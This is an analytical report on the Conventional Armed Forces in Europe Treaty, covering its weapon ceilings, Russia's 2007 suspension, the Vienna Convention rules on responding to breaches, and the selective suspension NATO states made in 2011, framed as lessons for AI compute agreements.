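# When one party breaks a multilateral arms treaty: the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty and its lessons for AI compute agreements

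## The CFE Treaty from signature to Russia's suspension, 1990–2007

When one state stops keeping an arms treaty that has many members, the others have to decide whether to go on limiting their own forces, and their choice may hurt or help the state that stopped. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) offers a long record of how states made that choice and what effect it had. Signed in 1990, it capped the heavy weapons of the NATO states and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Russia stopped implementing it in December 2007. Most of the other member states kept implementing it among themselves for nearly sixteen more years, and almost all of them gave it up between 2023 and 2025. Proposals for international limits on the computing power used for AI raise the same problem, with far less history to go on.

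### Ceilings and zones

NATO and the Warsaw Pact had discussed troop cuts in central Europe since 1973 without result. They opened new negotiations in Vienna in March 1989, and twenty-two states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. The signatories mainly wanted to make it impossible to prepare a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe, so they limited the five kinds of weapon that such an attack needs: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Diplomats call these treaty-limited equipment.

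The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) reproduces the text, which defines each weapon category in detail. For instance, a tracked vehicle counted as a battle tank if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes empty and carried a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle. Article II listed the signatories by name in a Western group of sixteen states and an Eastern group of six. Each group had the same ceilings (the most weapons of a given type that a party or group may hold): 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

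Equal totals alone would still have let either side mass its tanks on the border between the two Germanies, so the negotiators added limits by area. These limits covered only ground weapons in active units.

| Area | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, Atlantic to the Urals | 16,500 | 27,300 | 17,000 |
| The same without the flanks | 11,800 | 21,400 | 11,000 |
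| The same without Spain, Portugal and the Moscow and Volga-Ural military districts | 10,300 | 19,260 | 9,100 |
| Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Benelux states | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
| The flanks | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |

The areas around Germany were nested. A group could move weapons outwards from the centre, but inwards only up to the smaller area's ceiling. The flanks lay outside these areas and covered Norway, Iceland, Greece, Turkey, Bulgaria, Romania and four Soviet military districts in the north and south. Their ceiling kept forces from gathering at the two ends of the continent for an encircling attack. In addition to its limit for active units, each group could keep 3,500 tanks in storage, behind a fence with no more than three gates, and the owner normally had to give 42 days' notice before taking them out.

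Each group then had to divide its ceilings among its members. Article VI barred any single state from holding more than about a third of all the equipment in the area, which for tanks meant 13,300, a rule that in practice concerned the Soviet Union. Within that limit, the members of each group agreed on a maximum for each state and notified all the parties. A state could raise its maximum on 90 days' notice, but if the group was already at its ceiling, another member had to lower its own maximum by the same amount. A state that reduced its holdings without lowering its maximum freed no room for others. After the Soviet Union broke up, eight successor states divided its share through the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992), signed in Tashkent.

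### Checking and consultation

Every year each party gave the others a detailed account of its forces and their locations, and it notified them when the data changed. Inspectors then compared the account with what they found. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, each state had a quota of inspections it could carry out and a quota it had to accept, including some "challenge" inspections at undeclared sites. States could not shield their allies by using up those quotas on friendly visits. They also could not interfere with satellites and other national means of observation.

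Complaints went to the Joint Consultative Group, a standing body of all the parties. It decided by consensus, which the treaty defined as the absence of any objection, so a state accused of a violation could block a finding against itself. A party could withdraw permanently on 150 days' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty did not provide for suspension, in which a state stops carrying out its obligations but remains a party and can resume them later, so the legality of Russia's later suspension is disputed.

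### What the parties destroyed

Each state had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force in November 1992 to reduce its equipment to its ceilings, with a quarter of the reductions due within 16 months and 60 per cent within 28. It could scrap the surplus, convert some vehicles to civilian use, put items on static display or use some types as targets.

Estimates of the reductions under the treaty range from 50,000 items of equipment to more than 70,000. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* attributes the range to the different time frames used, and the individual figures support this. RFE/RL's *Russia* (2007), a news report from the US-funded broadcaster, gives 50,000 items by 1995. A June 2007 press release from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) gives more than 60,000 since entry into force. Simonet's *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*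 (2025) counts more than 72,000 over twenty years, along with more than 5,500 on-site inspections. The sources also use different terms, including "destruction", "taken out of service" and "elimination", and the broader terms include equipment that was converted or put on display. The totals do not show how much equipment states would have scrapped anyway after the Cold War ended.

Compliance with the treaty was never complete. Lachowski (2008) reports in *Conventional arms control*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that Armenia and Azerbaijan both exceeded their ceilings until 2000–2001. Russia, which had sent extra equipment to its war in Chechnya, was formally in breach of its flank limits from 31 May 1999. The other parties protested but continued with the treaty, so by 2007 they already had some experience of living with a violation.

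### Two groups after one alliance had gone

The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved before the treaty entered into force. Russia inherited limits that now restricted where it could deploy forces within its own territory, and it wanted more freedom to move troops in the north and the Caucasus. Ukraine had a similar complaint. At the first review conference, in 1996, the parties agreed to a Flank Document that reduced the flank area but left the numerical limits unchanged.

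The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004, but all six remained in the treaty's Eastern group. Russia argued that NATO as a whole had therefore broken the Western ceilings. RIA Novosti (2007), the Russian state news agency, put the excess at 6,000 tanks, about 10,000 armoured vehicles, more than 5,000 artillery pieces and about 1,500 combat aircraft.

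Whether that was a violation depends on how one reads Article II. It describes the Western group as the parties that had signed or acceded to the Washington Treaty, NATO's founding document, and lists sixteen by name. Russia relied on the description, which the new members now met. If the list defined the group, they were outside it and the Western ceilings did not cover them. A state could change groups, and the treaty provided for a conference if one announced that it would, but none of the six formally did so.

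Russia's figures, as the news agency reported them, appear to describe what the six new members were allowed to own, on top of a Western group assumed to be full, rather than weapons in service. They are close to the new members' combined ceilings in the 1999 agreement that was to replace the group system, which were 6,850 tanks, 10,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,825 artillery pieces and 1,635 combat aircraft.

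The Russian complaint had more merit on the flanks. The same agreement gave Greece, Norway and Turkey territorial ceilings of 4,700 tanks between them, the whole of the old Western flank allowance. Bulgaria and Romania had another 2,850. Moving those two states into the Western group without changing the limits would have put the flank far over its ceiling on paper.

### The Adapted Treaty and the Istanbul commitments

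The thirty states then party to the treaty agreed on a remedy at the OSCE summit in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) sets out what became known as the Adapted Treaty. It would have abolished the groups and given each state two kinds of ceiling. A national ceiling covered the weapons a state owned, and a territorial ceiling covered all the ground weapons on its soil, including those of foreign armies. Germany, for example, could own 3,444 tanks and have 4,704 on its territory, which left room for its allies' tanks. Poland's ceilings were both 1,730, so it could host foreign tanks permanently only by keeping fewer of its own.

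For exercises and temporary deployments, a state could exceed its territorial ceiling by 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces. In exceptional circumstances, most states outside the flanks could exceed theirs by three times those amounts. Foreign equipment in the limited categories could be present only with the host state's explicit consent or under a UN Security Council resolution. Other European members of the OSCE could apply to join. Russia's flank limits remained in a milder form, as a sub-ceiling of 1,300 tanks for parts of its north-west and the North Caucasus.

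The Adapted Treaty needed ratification by all thirty parties. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it, and Ukraine never deposited its instrument of ratification. The NATO states would not ratify until Russia kept the promises it had made at the summit where the treaty was signed, known as the Istanbul commitments. In the *Joint Statement of the Russian Federation and Georgia* (1999), Russia undertook to cut its equipment in Georgia by the end of 2000 to 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces, the size of one ordinary temporary deployment under the Adapted Treaty. Russia also undertook to close bases in Georgia and to withdraw all its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002.

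Russia did much of this, but late. According to Lachowski, it removed its treaty-limited equipment from Moldova in 2001 and handed over its bases at Akhalkalaki and Batumi in Georgia during 2007. Russian troops and about 20,000 tonnes of ammunition and other equipment stayed in Trans-Dniester, a breakaway region of Moldova, where withdrawals had stopped after 2004. The other unresolved case was the Gudauta base in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. In the U.S. State Department's *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)*, Assistant Secretary of State Daniel Fried explained that Russia said it had left the base, Georgia disputed this, and Washington wanted a neutral team to check.

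### Who was at fault

NATO said its members had agreed to the Adapted Treaty on the basis of the Istanbul commitments, and that they were delaying ratification because Russia had not fully met those commitments. Russia called the link illegitimate, arguing that the commitments were political and that the troops were a matter between Russia and the two countries concerned. It said its soldiers in Trans-Dniester were peacekeepers and that the treaty did not apply to them.

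The text of the Adapted Treaty partly supports each side. Its preamble takes note of the Istanbul statements, so they were part of the bargain, but it calls them "political commitments". The rule on host-state consent covered only the five weapon categories, and Russia no longer had such weapons in Moldova. NATO was therefore delaying limits on tens of thousands of heavy weapons over a small force that had none. But Russia had accepted withdrawal dates and missed them, and Moldova and Georgia, both parties to the treaty, wanted the Russian troops on their territory gone. Lachowski reports that Germany and France leaned towards concessions while other allies insisted on linking ratification to the Istanbul commitments.

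Ratification alone would probably not have satisfied Russia either. Its chief negotiator, Anatoly Antonov, told reporters in June 2007 that Moscow wanted the Adapted Treaty in force so that it could renegotiate the flank limits, a step he called "an adaptation of the adapted CFE Treaty". The Hudson Institute, a US think tank, reported that Washington would consider changing those limits, but only after Russia had left Georgia and Moldova.

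Other disagreements contributed to the dispute. In April 2007 President Vladimir Putin proposed considering the suspension of Russia's obligations, while the United States was planning missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic and military facilities in Bulgaria and Romania. Russian officials later tried to separate missile defence from the treaty. The planned facilities also renewed the disagreement over the treaty's groups of states. The United States argued that the treaty allowed a Western state to station forces in an Eastern one, provided that the host agreed and the group ceilings were not exceeded. Lachowski also attributes Russia's harder line to its economic recovery and upcoming elections.

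### The six demands and the decree

On 28 May 2007 Russia asked for an extraordinary conference of the parties, which met in Vienna from 12 to 15 June. The Russian delegation made six demands, listed here with the dates from the timetable that Lachowski reproduces.

| Demand | Date in Russia's timetable |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members outside the treaty, to join it | 1 March 2008 |
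| Lower limits for NATO, to offset its enlargement | from 1 January 2008 |
| An end to the flank limits for Russia | 15 June 2008 |
| The Adapted Treaty in force, or at least in provisional use | 1 July 2008 |
| Talks on terms for new members and on further changes to the treaty | from 1 July 2008 |
| A definition of the "substantial combat forces" that NATO had promised in 1997 not to station permanently in new member states | draft by 1 October 2008 |

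The timetable also required the six former Warsaw Pact states to move formally into the Western group by 1 October 2007. Some of the demands were achievable, since the Baltic states had already said they would join the Adapted Treaty once it was in force. But NATO would not give up the flank limits or ratify the Adapted Treaty before the withdrawals. The conference ended without a final document. Russia refused inspections for a few days, then allowed them again.

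On 13 July 2007 Putin signed a decree suspending the treaty for Russia. The suspension was to take effect on 12 December, 150 days after notification, the same notice period the treaty set for withdrawal. In a statement sent to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (Loshchinin, 2007), the Foreign Ministry called the treaty "hopelessly outdated", complained of NATO's enlargement and of seven years without ratification, and said that the limits on Russia's own territory hindered the fight against terrorism. Russia would stop providing information and stop hosting or conducting inspections, and no ceiling would bind it. How much equipment it kept would depend in part on whether the other parties showed "adequate restraint".

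Russia was thus asking the other parties to keep observing limits it no longer considered itself bound by. At least one Russian analyst, A. A. Khramchikhin, thought Russia would lose more than it gained. In an August 2007 article summarised by Lachowski, he pointed out that Russia was not using its full quotas, so the ceilings barely constrained it. He put NATO's advantage in conventional forces at two or three to one, and warned that without the treaty the alliance could raise it to between ten and fifteen to one.

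## What the law lets the other parties do after a breach

When Russia stopped performing the CFE Treaty in December 2007, the other parties had to work out how they could lawfully respond. The treaty's only procedures for responding were consultation and withdrawal, so they relied on the general law of treaties, most of which is written down in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The United States and France never joined the Convention, but its rules on breach largely bind them too, because courts and governments accept those rules as customary law, which binds states without their signature.

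This report calls the state at fault the violator (the Convention's term is "defaulting State") and the others the remaining parties. If the remaining parties keep meeting their treaty obligations to each other, the result is partial survival. While doing so, they may also stop meeting their obligations to the violator, which is a selective suspension. A party that stops meeting its obligations to everyone has made a general suspension.

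### When a breach is serious enough

Article 60 of the Convention covers only a "material" breach, which it defines as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose (text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO, 1980). The wording goes back to the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists. The Commission chose "material" over "fundamental" because a state may have joined a treaty for the sake of a provision that looks secondary. Inspection rights in an arms treaty are a natural example.

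Read literally, the part about essential provisions makes any breach of such a provision material, however minor the breach. A state three tanks over its ceiling would be in material breach. But the International Law Commission also wrote that only serious breaches should allow suspension, which suggests a less literal reading.

A grave breach does not end a treaty by itself, but the other parties may invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty. If the accused state disputes the facts, they have to seek a peaceful settlement. Jurists had disagreed about how freely states should be able to leave a treaty after a breach. Some thought the injured state needed a strong right to abandon the treaty, since nobody else would enforce it. Others feared that governments would allege trivial or invented breaches to escape treaties they had come to dislike, and the International Law Commission found that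 states which denounced treaties had often done this.

### The three options in Article 60(2)

When a treaty has more than two parties, Article 60(2) gives the other parties three options after a breach. Under option (a), they can unanimously suspend all or part of the treaty, or terminate it, either for the violator alone or for everyone. Terminating it for the violator alone amounts to expulsion. The violator has no vote. Only option (a) allows termination, but unanimity is hard to reach in a large treaty. Twenty-nine states, including Russia's close ally Belarus, would have had to agree to respond to Russia this way.

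Limb (b) lets a party "specially affected" by the breach suspend the treaty on its own, but only between itself and the violator. The Convention does not define "specially affected", though a state facing the violator's extra weapons across a border would be an obvious candidate. The International Law Commission compared a specially affected party to the injured party in a two-state treaty, and thought it unfair for the violator to keep enforcing the treaty against its victim. The Commission did not allow that party to terminate the treaty, because the remaining parties had interests in it too.

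Limb (c) goes furthest. It lets any party except the violator suspend the whole treaty between itself and every other party, without asking the others or showing special injury. This applies only if the treaty is "of such a character" that a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" with respect to further performance.

The International Law Commission gave disarmament as its example of such a treaty. If one state starts to rearm, a second may want to rearm to protect itself. But it has promised the same limits to every other party, so rearming would wrong them all, while keeping its promise would leave it exposed. The Commission concluded that the second state must be free to suspend the treaty towards everyone. Parties that did nothing wrong then lose that state's limits as well. The Commission's draft let a party "suspend" in this situation. The 1969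 conference changed this to invoking the breach "as a ground for suspending", which makes the Convention's notice procedure apply.

### Duties that depend on everyone's performance

The idea behind limb (c) is older than the 1966 draft. Fitzmaurice's *Report on the Law of Treaties* (1957), written while he led the Commission's work on the subject, sorted the duties in multilateral treaties into three kinds. Some, such as diplomatic immunity, are reciprocal and run between pairs of states. If Japan mistreats French diplomats, France can withdraw privileges from Japan's embassy without affecting Brazil's. Others are interdependent, because each state performs only on the understanding that all the rest do, and here too disarmament was the standard case. Duties of the third kind, which he called integral, bind each state whatever the others do. A state must treat prisoners of war humanely even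 if its enemy does not, and Article 60(5) accordingly bars states from suspending humanitarian protections in response to a breach.

A treaty can contain more than one kind of duty. The CFE Treaty's ceilings were interdependent, but its data exchanges and inspections took place largely between pairs of states.

Whether a breach undermines everyone's position also depends on who commits it, although limb (c) says only "one party". Iceland was a party to the CFE Treaty but has no army, so if it had somehow broken its limits, no government in Europe would have needed to rethink its defences. A breach by Russia was more serious because Russia was an essential party, one without which the others would not have accepted limits. The most sensible reading of limb (c) therefore takes account of how important the violator is to the treaty. Even when an essential party commits the breach, the remaining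 parties may differ about what they have lost. Greece and Turkey, for example, had reasons to value each other's limits whatever Russia did.

The International Law Commission used a similar test for reservations, the exceptions that states attach when they join a treaty. A reservation needs every party's acceptance if the small number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that each state's consent depended on all parties applying the whole treaty.

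### Consent and changed circumstances

The parties can also suspend a treaty without relying on a breach. Article 57 allows this where the treaty provides for it, or at any time if all the parties consent, and here the violator's consent is needed too. One case the International Law Commission had in mind was a state in temporary difficulties, which the others could excuse for a while without giving up the treaty themselves. Russia had neither a suspension clause nor the other parties' consent to rely on, and several parties objected to its argument that its right to withdraw included a lesser right to suspend. Article 58 also lets some of the parties suspend provisions among themselves, but only if this leaves the others' rights intact and is compatible with the treaty's purpose.

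Article 62 deals with a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can rely on such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. If one state's breach caused the change, the remaining parties may rely on it, but the violator may not.

Courts have been reluctant to accept this plea. The main modern authority is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its share of the works in 1989 and declared the treaty terminated in May 1992, citing among other things the political upheaval since 1977, the project's declining profitability and new environmental knowledge. The Court rejected these arguments because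 the political conditions of 1977 were not closely enough tied to a scheme for energy, flood control and navigation, profits had not fallen far enough to transform the parties' duties, and the treaty's own articles allowed the parties to respond to environmental findings. It held that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed "only in exceptional cases".

An arms treaty meets part of this test more easily, since it is hard to deny that an adversary's participation was an essential basis for accepting limits on one's own army. It is harder to show that the change was unforeseen, because an exit clause shows that the treaty's drafters expected some party might leave. In its commentary, which the United Nations reprinted for the 1969 conference, the Commission thought the rule would "seldom or never" matter for treaties that a party could end by giving notice. The CFE Treaty allowed withdrawal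 on notice, yet most of the states that suspended it from 2023 onwards cited changed circumstances.

The International Court of Justice also rejected Hungary's argument that Czechoslovakia's breach justified terminating their treaty. Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the Danube when Hungary gave notice of termination, and Hungary's own earlier breach had helped cause the diversion. Both states eventually broke the treaty, but the Court refused to hold that their breaches had ended it because it feared the effect on treaties in general. It also held that only a breach of the treaty itself can justify terminating it. NATO's refusal to ratify the Adapted Treaty was therefore a weak basis for a Russian claim of breach, since the 1990 treaty contained no duty to ratify its successor.

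### Giving notice

A state that relies on any of these grounds has to follow Article 65. It must notify the other parties of the step it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, it may carry out the step through a formal written instrument. Portugal followed this procedure closely when it suspended the CFE Treaty. It announced its intention in November 2023, asked for any objections within three months, received none and suspended the treaty in February 2024.

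If a party objects, the parties must seek a settlement by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or similar means. If they reach none within a year, either side can start conciliation, but the conciliators' report is not binding. A determined state can therefore act on its own view of the law, and the dispute may never reach a judge. A state that gave no notice may still raise the breach later if another party demands that it perform the treaty.

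Hungary had given six days' notice, and the International Court of Justice found its termination premature. The Court referred to a duty to settle the length of notice through good-faith consultation, and set no fixed period for customary law.

### Countermeasures

The law of countermeasures lies outside the Vienna Convention. The International Law Commission left the consequences of wrongdoing out of its 1966 draft of the Convention to study them separately, and completed its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts draw on them heavily. They allow an injured state to temporarily stop performing a duty it owes the violator in order to bring the violator back into compliance. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply, and must normally give notice and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate to the injury, must as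 far as possible allow it to resume the duty later, and must end once the violator complies. The response may not breach the ban on using force or humanitarian obligations that forbid reprisals.

Under the 2001 Articles, which borrow the test from limb (c), every other party to an interdependent treaty counts as injured by a breach. An injured state may respond by suspending a duty it owes the violator under a different treaty. It could answer an arms violation by withholding a trade concession, for example, if the response was proportionate. The International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube in response to Hungary's breach was unlawful because taking control of a shared river was disproportionate.

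A countermeasure excuses conduct only towards the violator. If the same act breaks a promise to an innocent state, that state still has a valid complaint.

### Three states and one cap

These routes lead to different outcomes, as a small example shows. States A, B and C agree that each will hold no more than 100 missile launchers, send the others a yearly list and accept inspections. C then builds up to 140.

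| Route | Who has to act | The treaty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No response | Nobody | All three caps still bind, and C remains in breach |
| Article 60(2)(a), towards C only | A and B together | A and B owe each other the cap; C and the other two owe each other nothing |
| Article 60(2)(a), for everyone | A and B together | No cap binds anyone, either for a time or for good |
| Article 60(2)(b) | B, if specially affected | B and C owe each other nothing, but A owes both of them its cap and they owe A theirs |
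| Article 60(2)(c) | A alone | A may pass 100; B and C still owe each other the cap |
| Article 57, by consent | A, B and C | Whatever they agree, such as a temporary allowance of 140 for C |
| Article 62 | A alone, if C's participation was essential and the change unforeseen | A suspends as under (c), or leaves for good |
| Countermeasure | A alone | All three caps still bind; A withholds its list from C and refuses C's inspectors until C is back at 100 |

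Suspension may also have a drawback for A and B, because Article 72 of the Convention releases both sides from performing towards each other while it lasts. If A and B together suspend the treaty towards C, its 140 launchers stop being a continuing violation, although C remains responsible for its earlier violation. A countermeasure leaves C's duty in force, so A and B can keep demanding that C return to 100. That was useful to the United States and Britain in 2011, when they stopped sending Russia data and accepting its inspectors but insisted that Russia was still bound.

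The arrangement in the row for limb (c) is unstable. Once A has suspended, B owes the cap only to C, which is ignoring it, so B will probably suspend too. In a treaty with thirty parties, suspensions could take much longer to spread, because the parties that stay in still benefit from one another's compliance.

Article 60 entitles the remaining parties to respond to a breach but does not oblige them to, so the treaty continues if they do nothing. Under Article 55, a treaty survives when its membership drops below the number it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise. The International Law Commission reasoned that parties unwilling to continue in a smaller group could end the treaty together or use their own rights to withdraw.

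### Owing a ceiling to one state and not another

A state can legally release itself from a ceiling towards the violator alone. In the example, B can use limb (b) against C, and C then has no right to complain about the size of B's arsenal. But if B builds a 101st launcher, it still breaks its promise to A. B therefore cannot lawfully exceed the cap until every other state to which it owes the cap has released it too.

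B can send its list to A but not to C, and admit A's inspectors but not C's. A might pass the list on, but this still deprives C of something. C continues to benefit from B's restraint, because B holds fewer launchers than it would without the treaty, whether or not B still owes C that restraint.

Two kinds of provision can avoid this problem. The first is a limit that protects mainly one state, such as a limit on launchers near C's border. A might readily excuse B from such a limit, and B could then stop observing it toward C in practice. The second is a clause that raises every party's cap when one of them exceeds its own, so that what A can demand of B changes along with what C can demand. An ordinary ceiling that is the same for everybody and has no such clause does not allow a selective response.

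Belarus tried a selective suspension under the CFE Treaty. The depositary's record, kept by the Netherlands, shows that on 30 October 2023 Belarus invoked Article 60 to suspend the treaty towards Poland and the Czech Republic, and promised to perform in good faith towards the other parties. Poland objected. Even if the suspension was valid, Belarus still owed its ceilings to all the other parties, so it could withhold data and inspections from Poland and the Czech Republic but could not lawfully exceed those ceilings. In June 2024 it suspended the treaty without limiting the suspension to particular states.

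## How the other parties kept the treaty without Russia, 2007–2022

Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty took effect on 12 December 2007, two days before the parties were due to exchange their yearly military data in Vienna. The NATO members had to decide whether to give Russia theirs. The Moscow Times reported that they would hand the data over as usual. In a joint statement, they regretted Russia's decision and said they had "chosen not to respond in kind at this stage".

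That stage lasted almost four years, until November 2011, when the NATO members stopped giving Russia data and receiving its inspectors. They kept meeting their treaty obligations to every other party. This selective suspension continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and broke down only after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### What Russia stopped and what it still offered

According to the U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011), an annual report the Senate requires, Russia sent no annual data after the suspension and no half-yearly data on its flank zone. It gave no notice when it reorganised its forces or when a unit's holdings of limited equipment changed by a tenth or more. It also refused every inspection, although the treaty gives a state almost no right to turn inspectors away from a declared site. NATO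 members still sent 31 inspection requests in the first eleven months of 2010. By the end of that November they had received a total of 90 refusals, which they regularly protested in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing body.

According to Graef, Russia promised instead to keep supplying aggregate figures for its weapons as a sign of "good will". Other governments could learn from a national total roughly how many tanks Russia owned, but not which regiments had them or where those regiments were, so an inspector could not have compared the figure with what stood at a particular base.

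Much of Russia's quarrel with the treaty concerned the flanks, so the location of its forces mattered. On the day the suspension began, a senior Russian officer told the news agency Interfax that two mountain brigades were now in Dagestan and Karachayevo-Cherkessia, in the North Caucasus, outside the flank limits. Moscow also said it did not expect to exceed the treaty's ceilings.

### The objections and Russia's reply

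Six states lodged formal objections. Britain and Romania wrote on 11 December 2007, the day before the suspension took effect, according to the depositary's record. Romania said only that it disagreed. Britain reserved the right to treat the suspension as an unlawful, material breach, and Turkey reserved a similar right in January 2008. The United States and Canada argued that neither the treaty nor customary law allowed the suspension, so Russia's obligations remained in force. Both said they would take Russia's compliance into account when deciding on their own compliance. The Czech Republic added in May 2008 that the parties had not consented to any suspension.

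Russia answered on 30 July 2008, claiming that the CFE Treaty's withdrawal clause also provided for suspension, as Article 57 of the Vienna Convention requires. It argued that a right to withdraw must include a right to suspend, under the maxim *in plus stat minus* ("the greater includes the lesser"). Russia called this a general principle of law and said the International Court of Justice had followed the same logic in rulings on its own jurisdiction. It also claimed support from the International Law Commission's drafting papers, and pointed out that the Convention's preamble leaves customary law in force for questions the Convention does not regulate.

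The argument from the preamble is the weakest. Article 42 of the Convention permits suspension only under the treaty concerned or under the Convention, so the Convention regulates the question. Russia can therefore use the maxim only to interpret the CFE Treaty's withdrawal clause, and it cited no judgment or passage in the drafting papers to support that interpretation.

Even as a way of reading the clause, the maxim works only if suspension is a smaller step than withdrawal. It was smaller in one respect, since Russia could come back. But a state that withdrew from the CFE Treaty lost its seat in the Joint Consultative Group, and with it the power to block decisions. It also had to face a conference of all the parties, and it had no simple way to rejoin, because the 1990 treaty had no clause for admitting new members. These consequences gave a dissatisfied state some reason to stay and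 comply. By suspending, Russia shed its duties and avoided all of them. The suspension was not very temporary either. By late 2010 Russian officials were saying that they would consider only the unratified Adapted Treaty and would not resume the existing one.

Russia's position still had some merit. A valid suspension releases both sides, so by its own reasoning Russia had no claim to other parties' data, and it acknowledged this in 2011. A state that is not allowed to suspend a treaty may withdraw instead, which is harder to undo. Germany, which was not among the six objectors, used reasoning close to Russia's when it suspended the treaty in November 2023. It cited extraordinary events that had harmed its supreme interests and waited 150 days, taking both the wording and the waiting period from the withdrawal clause. But Germany also argued that the basis of the treaty had changed, and the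 United States, Britain and Italy relied on changed circumstances alone.

The objectors had the better case, in my view of the texts' plain sense, though no court ever ruled on it.

 None of the six went on to invoke the breach as a ground for suspending the treaty in turn.

### NATO's offers and the talks of 2010–2011

The remaining parties kept exchanging data and accepting inspections. In late 2007, the NATO members among them also offered Russia a "parallel actions package", which they formally endorsed in March 2008. They would begin ratifying the Adapted Treaty while Russia was still withdrawing from Georgia and Moldova, instead of waiting until it had left, and would try to finish soon after the withdrawal was complete.

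The Carnegie Council's *European/Eurasian Security and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (2011), a conference paper, describes this package as a serious shift in NATO's position. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia agreed to join the Adapted Treaty, and NATO was willing to discuss weapon ceilings and the flank zones once the treaty was in force. The package addressed four of the six demands Russia made in June 2007, though it offered only later talks on two of them.

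The two sides had made little progress by August 2008, when Russia and Georgia went to war. Afterwards Russia kept troops in Abkhazia and South Ossetia and recognised both regions as independent states, which made it much harder to negotiate a Russian withdrawal from Georgia. The allies repeated their offer through 2009. American officials called the discussions professional but said the Russians showed no flexibility.

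The war also cast doubt on Russia's reasons for suspending the treaty. Felgenhauer (2015), in *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced*, argues that the Kremlin may mainly have wanted to end inspections, since the ceilings, apart from the flank limits, hardly restricted Russia. In November 2007 General Yuri Baluyevsky, then chief of the General Staff, complained to the Russian parliament that the treaty let the United States "constantly monitor Russian troops". Felgenhauer thinks inspections could have given warning of the attack on Georgia. Inspectors saw only a limited number of sites each year, so they might have missed the preparations. But his account of the motive fits Russia's decision to offer national totals while withholding locations.

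A better chance came under President Barack Obama, who wanted to repair relations with Moscow. In February 2010 the United States appointed the diplomat Victoria Nuland as special envoy for conventional forces in Europe. In June NATO proposed a short framework agreement on principles to guide full negotiations in 2011. American and Russian officials met seven times in the second half of the year. The thirty treaty parties and the six NATO members outside the treaty also met six times in Vienna. By November the State Department saw new Russian flexibility on key issues, and President Dmitry Medvedev told an OSCE summit on 1 December that he hoped "to finally break the deadlock". NATO leaders had warned at their Lisbon summit, as they had in 2009, that a situation in which they implemented the treaty and Russia did not "cannot continue indefinitely".

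The talks failed over Georgia. According to Schmidt (2017), in *Strukturprobleme eines Neustarts der konventionellen Rüstungskontrolle in Europa*, the United States wanted to tie the Adapted Treaty's rule on host-state consent to restoring Georgia's borders as they were before the 2008 war. Russia refused and left the talks in May 2011.

*US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty* (Eurasia Daily Monitor, 2011) reports that Russian officials explained their refusal later that year by saying that Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as sovereign states, had consented to the Russian bases. Accepting that only Georgia could consent would have meant withdrawing Russia's recognition of them. The United States could hardly sign a rule on consent that left open who could give it. The talks stopped over this dispute rather than over the weapon numbers the treaty existed to regulate.

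### The selective suspension of November 2011

On 22 November 2011 the United States told the Joint Consultative Group that it would immediately stop sending Russia its annual data and notifications and stop accepting Russian inspections. The allies had agreed on this step in Brussels, but each announced it separately, on 22 or 29 November. Georgia joined them on 29 November. Moldova hesitated, then notified the depositary on 13 December, just before the annual data exchange.

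Ukraine did not follow until early 2015, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025). Russia had by then held Crimea for most of a year. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Kazakhstan announced no such measure against Russia, so twenty-five of the twenty-nine parties other than Russia eventually took part.

Britain said it was ceasing to perform some of its duties towards Russia "in the hope that it will encourage the Russian Federation to return". In their notes, Britain and the United States both promised to keep performing the treaty towards the other parties, "including with respect to numerical limitations on conventional armaments and equipment". Neither note listed these ceilings among the duties being suspended towards Russia, so on a strict reading both governments still owed Russia compliance with them.

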